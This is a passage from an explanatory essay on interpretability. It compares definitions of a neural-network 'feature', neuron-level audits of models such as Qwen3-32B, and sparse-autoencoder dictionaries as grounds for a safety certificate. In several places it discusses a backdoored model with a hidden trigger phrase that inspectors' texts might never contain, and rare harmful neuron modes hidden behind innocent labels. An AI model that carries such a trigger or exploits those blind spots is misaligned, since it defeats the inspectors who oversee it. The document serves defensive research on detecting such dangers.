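Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues also objected in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that this definition is somewhat circular, because it defines objects in one network in terms of objects in another. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) avoids this circularity by suggesting, more loosely, that a feature is "a unit of data that is useful for future computations". The paper offers this as an intuition, not a definition, but it shifts the focus to how the model itself uses its activations. Several later definitions are attempts to make this idea precise.

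### Dictionary entries and the shortest description

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, "feature" now most often means an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. This definition specifies what belongs on the list, but the experimenter chooses the list's length, and the list leaves out the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

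Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a principled way to choose between dictionaries. They imagined sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each activation vector, says which entries are active and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total while keeping the loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

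$$\text{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min_{\text{SAE}}\ \text{DL}(\text{SAE}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Loss}(x,\hat{x}) < \varepsilon.$$

DL is the description length. With a large dataset, the bits needed to send the dictionary become negligible, and each activation vector takes at most about $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits. Here $L_0$ is the number of active entries, $B$ is the number of bits per coefficient, and $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to pick one of the $D$ entries.

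A published dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active at a time. Each active entry takes 7 bits for its coefficient and 14.6 bits to identify it, so the total is $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one active entry, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The 25,000-entry dictionary needs the fewest bits either way, but they acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because this dictionary loses some information and the alternatives don't.

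The criterion therefore rejects a dictionary that merely memorises its data. It also gives a rule for when a combination deserves its own entry. Suppose two properties A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. The dictionary can have two entries, for A and for B, or three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Three entries always give fewer active entries on average, but the description length depends on how often the properties occur together:

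- If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens. Signalling which entries are active costs 0.94 bits per token with two entries and 0.95 with three, so the combination doesn't get an entry.
- If they coincide on 8% of tokens, two entries still cost 0.94 bits but three cost only 0.69, so it does.

This answers the question of how many features there are, but the best dictionary can change with the tolerance, the dataset, or the scheme for encoding the entries. For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues showed that descriptions become shorter if "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, because the sender then needn't mention birds when there is no animal. Their only experiment was on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with the same error, the one with the shortest description had entries resembling pen strokes, whereas narrower dictionaries had small fragments of digits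 and wider ones had nearly whole digits. Pen strokes match what most people would regard as sensible parts of a digit, though Ayonrinde and colleagues make "no guarantees" that dictionary entries are the true factors behind the data.

The rule's main problem for safety is that it depends on frequency. A rare combination of A and B gets no entry, even if it is the only dangerous thing the model represents. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active entries must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. They have good reason to, since 25,000 entries form about 312 million pairs, too many for people to study. But inspectors can judge entries one at a time only if additivity also holds for dangers, and some dangers, such as lying, seem to come from combinations.

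### Irreducible features

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes features as units that can't be disentangled into simpler factors. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, worked out what this could mean mathematically. They define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that maps some of the model's inputs to points in $d$-dimensional space. The feature is reducible if someone can rotate and shift that space so that its coordinates divide into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, for which at least one of these conditions holds:

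- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Latitude and longitude might be an example, since knowing one may reveal little about the other.
- The feature is a mixture of two kinds of case that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog are an example if each breed has its own axis, because no dog is both a poodle and a spaniel.

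A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either of these. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle can't be divided into independent coordinates, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use these circles as units when they do arithmetic with days, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

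This definition gives a better count than dictionary entries do. It treats the circle as one feature, whereas a sparse autoencoder can divide it into many entries with similar directions. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar dictionary entries and examining the activations that each group rebuilt, so their search can miss whatever the autoencoder misses.

Irreducibility, however, is a weaker condition for membership than it looks. A one-dimensional feature is automatically irreducible because its single coordinate can't be divided into two groups. "Cat or car" therefore qualifies if it is expressed as a single number, as does every other function of the input whose value is a single number. For features with more dimensions, real data seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. One measures how much information the coordinate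 groups share under the best rotation, and the other measures how often the feature can be projected close to zero while it is active. By these scores, the weekday circle is less reducible than typical groups of entries, but there is no natural cutoff. The scores also depend on how often different inputs occur, so a change in the data could turn one feature into two.

Engels and colleagues proposed the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, which says that a language model's activations are sums of many irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If so, the features would cover all the activations. But the hypothesis doesn't follow from the definition of a feature.

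### Variables in a causal abstraction

Another approach, causal abstraction, starts from an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this approach treats the network as a detailed causal model with a huge number of parts. The researcher then proposes a simpler causal model as a hypothesis about what the network does. Features are the parts of the network that play the role of the simpler model's variables.

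Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes $S = a + b$, holds $S$ along a certain direction in its activations, and then adds $c$. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation along that direction with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, $S$ is now 9 and the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, identifies it as the central method of the early work.

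The test concerns what the network does with a direction, so it can show that a proposed feature is wrong, but more than one simpler model can pass it. A model that goes straight from three numbers to their sum, with no intermediate variables, is correct for any network that adds correctly, and it gives no features. The network is also a perfectly accurate model of itself, with every neuron as a variable, which gives as many features as there are neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the framework to define modular features and polysemantic neurons precisely, and to describe sparse autoencoders and many other methods in a common language. This makes it easier to say what a claim about features means, but the researcher still has to choose the level of detail.

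If a simpler model matched the network exactly on every input, a certificate could be based on the simpler model without leaving out any of the network's behaviour. But for a language model, the simpler model would have to cover everything from arithmetic to poetry, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that in practice researchers with large models aim for approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow for degrees of faithfulness. A simpler model that predicts the network correctly on 99.9% of inputs may be an excellent explanation, but the dangerous behaviour could be in the other 0.1%.

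### Components of the weights

The definitions so far concern inputs and activations. Since 2025, a group of researchers, first at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire, has tried to divide the weights into mechanisms instead, because training stores everything a network learns in its weights. Suppose one mechanism, spread over several layers, stores the fact that the sky is blue. It should then be possible to adjust the weights to remove this fact, changing the output only when it depends on that fact.

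Braun and colleagues trained a set of weight components to add up to a network's original weights, while keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible for any one input. They suggested defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to cats-or-cars, and a property could be a feature even if people didn't understand it.

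The requirement that components add up to the weights makes it harder to add arbitrary features. For example, a layer that doubles a number has a single weight, 2. A dictionary could describe this layer with separate entries for small, medium and large inputs, or with a thousand entries for narrower ranges. Weight components, however, must sum to 2. Someone could split the weight into $1 + 1$, but every non-zero input would then need both components, which is worse by the second criterion than needing one.

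Adding up to the weights isn't enough by itself, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, showed with a deliberately bad example. For each training input, one can invent a component that gives the right output for that input, and then add a last component that makes the total come out right. Only one component is needed per input, and the sum is exact, but the result is a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a further requirement. They write a weight matrix as

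$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where each subcomponent $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$ reads the activations along one direction and writes along another, and $\Delta$ is whatever remains. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the current token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The output must then stay nearly the same when each subcomponent is multiplied by any number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, in any combination. The lookup table fails, because leaving in the components meant for other inputs would ruin the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

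They applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed at each token. In a separate test, they varied the room available from half to four times this amount, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This test used a different rule for counting a subcomponent as in use, which may explain the lower figure. But when they gave more room to transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number of entries in use rose almost in proportion. Of the nine definitions, this one has the best evidence that the number of units depends on the model and not on the experimenter.

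The number of mechanisms isn't fully settled. Researchers must still group subcomponents into whole mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't carefully tune the setting that controls how many groups result. They also lack a principled measure of simplicity, without which a researcher could declare the whole network a single component. Limiting each subcomponent to one reading direction and one writing direction helps, but some subcomponents still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) argues for identifying a component by when it is active as well as by the directions it reads and writes. Two components with the same directions could then count as different mechanisms, so this choice also affects the total.

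If the list includes $\Delta$, it accounts exactly for the matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. No dictionary of activations does this. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, but one could list those separately. Without $\Delta$, the full set of subcomponents performed about as well as the model had after 82% of its training. With only the subcomponents judged important for each token, performance fell to the level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the short explanations of particular outputs omit a good deal, even though the full list omits little.

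The claim that the other subcomponents are unimportant has a similar gap. With 20 steps of search, the adversary could change the model's output only moderately by removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents. With 320 steps, it could change the output drastically, and the divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 to 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that hardly matter, but they admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough. A certificate would need that answer because it has to rule out rare failures.

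Exact coverage is also easy to overrate, because a list of all the individual weights has it too, and anyone with access to the model can print that list. The components are more useful than the raw weights only if they are the units in which the network computes. They seem to be in toy models. Braun and colleagues recovered most of the separate computations from a network that handled 100 inputs with 50 neurons across two layers, though some components covered two computations at once. For real language models, Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that such underlying mechanisms exist. They also haven't worked out how the subcomponents interact through the network's nonlinear functions, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on those interactions.

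### Natural latents

None of these definitions guarantees that two competent researchers would find the same features. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when a similar guarantee holds. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. The theorem concerns when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's.

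Divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so that $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$, where $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_i$.

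Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 1,000 flips and $X_2$ the rest. If the first half contains 700 heads, the second will probably contain about 700 too. But someone who already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time would learn nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because either half is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. The bias, rounded to a suitable precision, is therefore an approximate natural latent.

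Other facts about the flips meet only one of the conditions. The exact number of heads in the first half satisfies mediation, since it contains all the information the first half gives about the second, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second half. Whether most flips were heads is nearly redundant, because both halves usually give the same answer. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because someone who knew only that most flips were heads could still learn from the first half whether to expect 550 or 900 heads in the second.

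The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Roughly, whatever can be read from both halves is information they share, and all shared information has to pass through the mediator. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the error for the coin, assuming that every bias is equally likely beforehand. After seeing one half of the flips, the uncertainty about which side had the majority in the other half is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty for a single fair flip.

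A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so two natural latents over the same $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine each other, at least approximately. For example, one researcher might describe the coin by its probability of heads and another by the odds, and each could convert the other's figure. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent, so a latent that is a function of every possible alternative must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone.

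This provides a rule for deciding when two features are the same, which the other definitions lack, and the rule does not depend on what people find interpretable. It would be valuable to know that a feature in one dictionary had to reappear, in some form, in any adequate description of the same observations. But the theorem does not establish most of what a complete list requires.

The theorem takes $X_1$ and $X_2$ as given. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on some way of dividing up the observations. In a language model, the parts could be tokens, layers or groups of neurons, and a text of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs of tokens. Each choice of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has at most one natural latent, up to translation, but the theorem doesn't determine which choices belong on the list.

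A natural latent does not always exist either. An exact one exists only if the two parts each determine some quantity and are independent given that quantity. Many sets of variables have no such quantity apart from trivial ones.

Most importantly for safety, a dangerous computation needn't involve a natural latent. The model that misbehaves after reading a certain phrase is again an example. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two halves of a document and the phrase appears only in the first, the second may contain no trace of it. In that case, the presence of the phrase fails the redundancy condition, even though an inspector needs to know about it. A different choice of $X_1$ and $X_2$ might work, such as the activations of two later layers that both encode the phrase, but the inspector would have to know to look there.

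### The definitions compared

None of the nine definitions meets every requirement for a complete list. Weight components offer the best coverage, and natural latents offer the clearest rule for when two features are the same. Combining them might not work, because a weight component is a piece of a network, while a natural latent is a variable that explains some observations, and a network could compute with many components that match no natural latent. The shortest-description criterion comes closest to answering all three questions, but someone must first choose the data, the tolerance and the encoding.

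| A feature is ... | Does it settle what is a feature? | Does it settle how many there are? | Does it ensure nothing is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | Yes, but everything qualifies | Yes, but far too many to list | Yes, trivially |
| a property people can understand | Roughly | No | No, it omits whatever people don't understand |
| a property that gets a neuron in a large enough network | In principle, but hard to check | No, and there may be infinitely many | No, it can omit quirks of one model |
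| an entry in a sparse autoencoder | Yes, for a given dictionary | No, the experimenter sets the limit | No, there is reconstruction error |
| an entry in the dictionary with the shortest description | Yes, given the data, tolerance and encoding | Yes, given the same choices and no ties | Only up to the tolerance, on that data |
| an irreducible function of the input | By degrees, and every one-dimensional function passes | No | No, coverage is a separate hypothesis |
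| a variable in a causal abstraction | Yes, for a given simpler model | No, it depends on the level of detail | Only if the match is exact on every input |
| a property that activates a weight component | Mostly, but "simple" and "unimportant" are vague | Partly: the count of subcomponents was stable in a small model | Yes for the weights, if the list includes the remainder |
| a natural latent | Yes, for a given division of the observations | At most one per division, but many divisions | No |

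## Can a network's own neurons serve as the list?

A team could avoid these disputes by listing the model's neurons. The architecture fixes them, so anyone who has the weights can count them and give each one an address, such as "layer 28, neuron 2760". Nobody has to decide whether something is really a neuron, or whether two neurons are the same. An engineer could renumber the neurons in a layer without changing the model's behaviour, but this would only reorder the list.

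For the feed-forward layers, then, "we have listed them all" has a definite meaning and is easy to make true. The list also has no reconstruction error. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the layer's output is exactly

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its vector. (Some models also add a constant, which one could list separately.)

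But a complete list of neurons, like a printout of all the weights, doesn't help an inspector by itself. People must also be able to say what each neuron does. Listing the neurons therefore establishes premises 1 and 2 of the certificate for these layers, but leaves the difficulty in premise 4, that inspectors have judged every entry correctly. Until recently, meeting premise 4 looked hopeless because most neurons seemed to make no sense.

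### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things came from an image model, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked worse. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron scored 0 on the paper's 0-to-14 rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

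Researchers had other reasons to look beyond neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recall that automated explanations of neurons changed with the dataset, that representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and that a single fact seemed to involve many neurons. Most of them moved to sparse autoencoders and other learned features.

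Some researchers kept working with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders. Roughly, this means that explaining one of a model's outputs need not take more neurons than dictionary entries. They used this result to trace circuits directly between neurons.

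### Cammarata's estimate

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied superposition, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons, so making them interpretable without enlarging the model is good evidence against superposition in this case. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car,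 but didn't combine unrelated things in a single neuron.

The essay also withdraws a famous example. Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Requiring a later neuron to read the combination is a stricter test than researchers have usually applied. For example, Gurnee and colleagues showed that the sum of three neurons' activations picks out "social security", but by this standard it would count as superposition only if a later part of the network read that sum.

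Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related things as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

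For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They concern poles, which are the positive and negative activations of a neuron taken separately. Neurons in this model can have negative activations because each one multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

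Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the incoming vector, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second factor determines the activation's sign. A positive activation adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so positive and negative activations can have quite different functions.

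Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. The model's published configuration gives 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, so it has

$$64 \times 25{,}600 = 1{,}638{,}400 \text{ neurons}, \quad\text{or}\quad 3{,}276{,}800 \text{ poles}.$$

| Cammarata's category | Share of poles | Number of poles in Qwen3-32B |
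|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | about 2.95 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% | 65,536 to 131,072 |

That leaves an average of 1,000 to 2,000 unexplained poles in every layer. They may all be harmless, but inspectors couldn't certify that without knowing what they do. Studying the unexplained poles in all layers for an hour each would take 33 to 66 years of one person's working time. A large company could pay for that or hand the work to AI agents, so cost is probably not the main obstacle. It is less clear that an extra hour of study would explain them.

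The estimate also comes from samples, and a sample can't establish a claim about every pole. Suppose 0.03% of the poles, or 983 of them, had a dangerous function. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them, because $(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.05$. Even a full audit would need very accurate labels. If 99.9% of the labels were right, about 3,300 would still be wrong.

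### Goodfire's tests

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A label that describes only a neuron's strong activations should therefore cover most of what it does.

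Average loss can hide rare failures, though. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If it averages 2, a 2.9% increase is 0.058. Every token's loss could rise by that amount, or the whole increase could fall on one token in a hundred, where the loss would rise by 5.8 and the correct token would become about 330 times less likely. The second case would be much worse for a safety certificate.

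*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply, points out that the test left one expert, which is always on, untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but these made up a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

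This makes it harder to explain how a large model arrives at an output. An inspector who wanted to show that certain neurons take no part in a circuit might have to follow hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token. Individual neurons aren't necessarily hard to label, since a large model may use more of them because it represents more information about each token. The same writer plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

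Tigges and colleagues also studied how many different things a neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

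Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and then tested the descriptions:

- A second model, given only a description, could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from the description recovered 73% of the damage that the researchers thought it possible to restore.
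- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results are far better than the audits of 2023, and the last is especially impressive because it required new text. But comparison with random text is an easy test. The description "legal terms" would pass even if the neuron fired only on contract law, because random passages rarely contain legal terms. The 73% also leaves more than a quarter of the recoverable effect unexplained. These descriptions seem good enough to help a researcher decide where to look, but a certificate would need descriptions that left out nothing dangerous.

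### What a neuron adds

In a study at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so it misses this effect.

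Researchers can read what a neuron adds with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into words. A Jacobian describes how a small change at one point in a network would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text. They also note that some positions contribute a lot of noise, so the lens's errors can carry over into labels based on it.

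Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's 2–4%, because it is a share of cases, not of neurons, and covers only contributions made at the same time. A neuron that adds one concept in some texts and subtracts an unrelated one in others wouldn't count.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This makes labelling easier, because inspectors don't have to interpret outputs differently for each layer. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can involve many neurons and still be readable.

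### What counts as one job?

The "John" neuron has two jobs if judged by what makes it fire, but one if judged by what it adds. So although researchers no longer have to define a feature, they still have to define a job, because the claim that "90% have one main job" depends on that definition.

One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period, and it often fires when the next word is "boat". Whether this is one job or several depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. Cammarata advises against relying heavily on any single score, and reports that in small samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

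*NeuronScope* (2026) describes the same kind of unit differently. It starts from the view that many neurons activate on several semantically distinct patterns, and has AI agents write an explanation of each neuron that covers these patterns. In three open models, these explanations predicted activations better than explanations written in a single pass. A neuron that responds to several patterns can still be described accurately, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other. But the result suggests that a label naming only a neuron's main role will often leave something out.

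Cammarata thinks little in interpretability depends on exactly where one draws the line, and that it matters more why several things share a neuron. This is probably right for understanding networks, but a safety certificate has to rule out exceptions. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. That mode is harmless, but a neuron with a rare harmful mode would look much the same, and its innocent label would be correct nearly all the time.

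Disagreements of this kind are still easier to handle than disagreements about what a feature is. Two researchers who disagree about the Titanic neuron are talking about the same neuron, and either can switch it off and see what changes.

### Texts that nobody has examined

A label also depends on the texts that researchers used to write it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a model is valuable for what it predicts in new situations. It calls for tests on nonsense text, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

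If an attacker trains a hidden trigger phrase into a model and one neuron detects it, a list of all the neurons is certain to include that neuron. This is an advantage over several of the definitions of a feature, which could leave the trigger out. But if the phrase never occurs in the texts the inspectors use, they will label the neuron by whatever else activates it or classify it as unexplained.

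Writing new text to activate neurons could help, and Tigges and colleagues showed that AI agents can do this well. But the agents wrote the text from a description of the neuron, so the method is better at finding extreme examples of a known function than at finding a function nobody has suspected. A search that started from the neuron's weights might do better, since the weights determine how it responds to every possible incoming vector. Inspectors would still have to work out which texts could produce the vectors that activate the neuron.

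### Attention and combinations of neurons

A list of neurons leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. In Qwen3-32B, attention has about 6 billion of the 31 billion weights, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. So premise 3, that everything the model does runs through the list, is false if the list contains only neurons.

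The obvious remedy is to add the attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. The architecture determines these too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 64 layers with 64 query heads each, which would add 4,096 entries. But each head carries a vector of 128 numbers, whereas a neuron's activation is one number. An engineer could rotate that vector, as with the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect the individual numbers to mean anything. Inspectors would have to label each head as a whole or look for meaningful directions inside it, which would bring back the problem of defining a feature.

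Within the feed-forward layers, the units that matter may be groups of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, were less faithful to the network and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits, so it may be a poor guide to current language models. But Shone and Dunlap's result on facts raises the same problem in a current type of model. If a fact is spread across many readable neurons, inspectors can label all of them correctly without the fact appearing in any label, and the same could be true of something dangerous.

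### What this restores of the 2022 hope

If there were no superposition, neurons would provide the "universal quantifier" that Elhage and colleagues wanted. The 2026 work suggests that current models are much closer to this case than most researchers believed. It doesn't establish that superposition is absent, and nobody has yet run all of these tests on one model. Cammarata's figures, Goodfire's experiments and most of what Shone and Dunlap describe concern different models.

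If the results hold up, the biggest gain is that inspectors could tell what they had failed to explain. Neurons' addresses form a series, as Moseley's atomic numbers did, so any gaps in the labels are visible. A team that had tried to label all 3,276,800 poles of Qwen3-32B could publish the addresses of the 100,000 or so it didn't understand, and other researchers could work on those. A team couldn't publish a similar list of the features that a dictionary had failed to find. But inspectors still couldn't use the gaps to find wrong labels or dangers that don't belong to any single neuron.

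Listing neurons also partly restores the hope of finding dangers nobody had thought to look for. An inspector who went through every neuron would reach the ones responsible for such a danger, but would recognise it only if it showed in the texts examined or in what those neurons add.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the 2022 proposal, has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating misbehaviour. Neurons may be useful for this work well before anyone has labelled them all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, already use selected neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

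## How complete and how correct are the feature lists made so far?

Most of the feature lists made so far are dictionaries from sparse autoencoders, and researchers have returned to neurons only recently. Since 2023, researchers have tested these dictionaries for completeness and correctness and found problems with all four premises that a certificate depends on: that the listed features are the model's own (premise 1), that the list contains all of them (premise 2), that everything the model does runs through them (premise 3), and that inspectors judge each entry correctly (premise 4).

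### What the early dictionaries left out

To test completeness, researchers usually replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and run the rest of the model as normal. If the dictionary has captured everything the later layers use, the model's predictions won't change.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions built from the listed features, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 25, it is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 25 equally likely tokens. Pythia-70M was already a weak model, and this increase came from replacing the activations at a single point.

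In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

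The team also looked for particular gaps. They confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. To find out whether a concept such as a borough had its own entry, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it and had Claude explain each of the five most active entries. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Even in the largest dictionary, they found entries for only about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, so about 13 had none.

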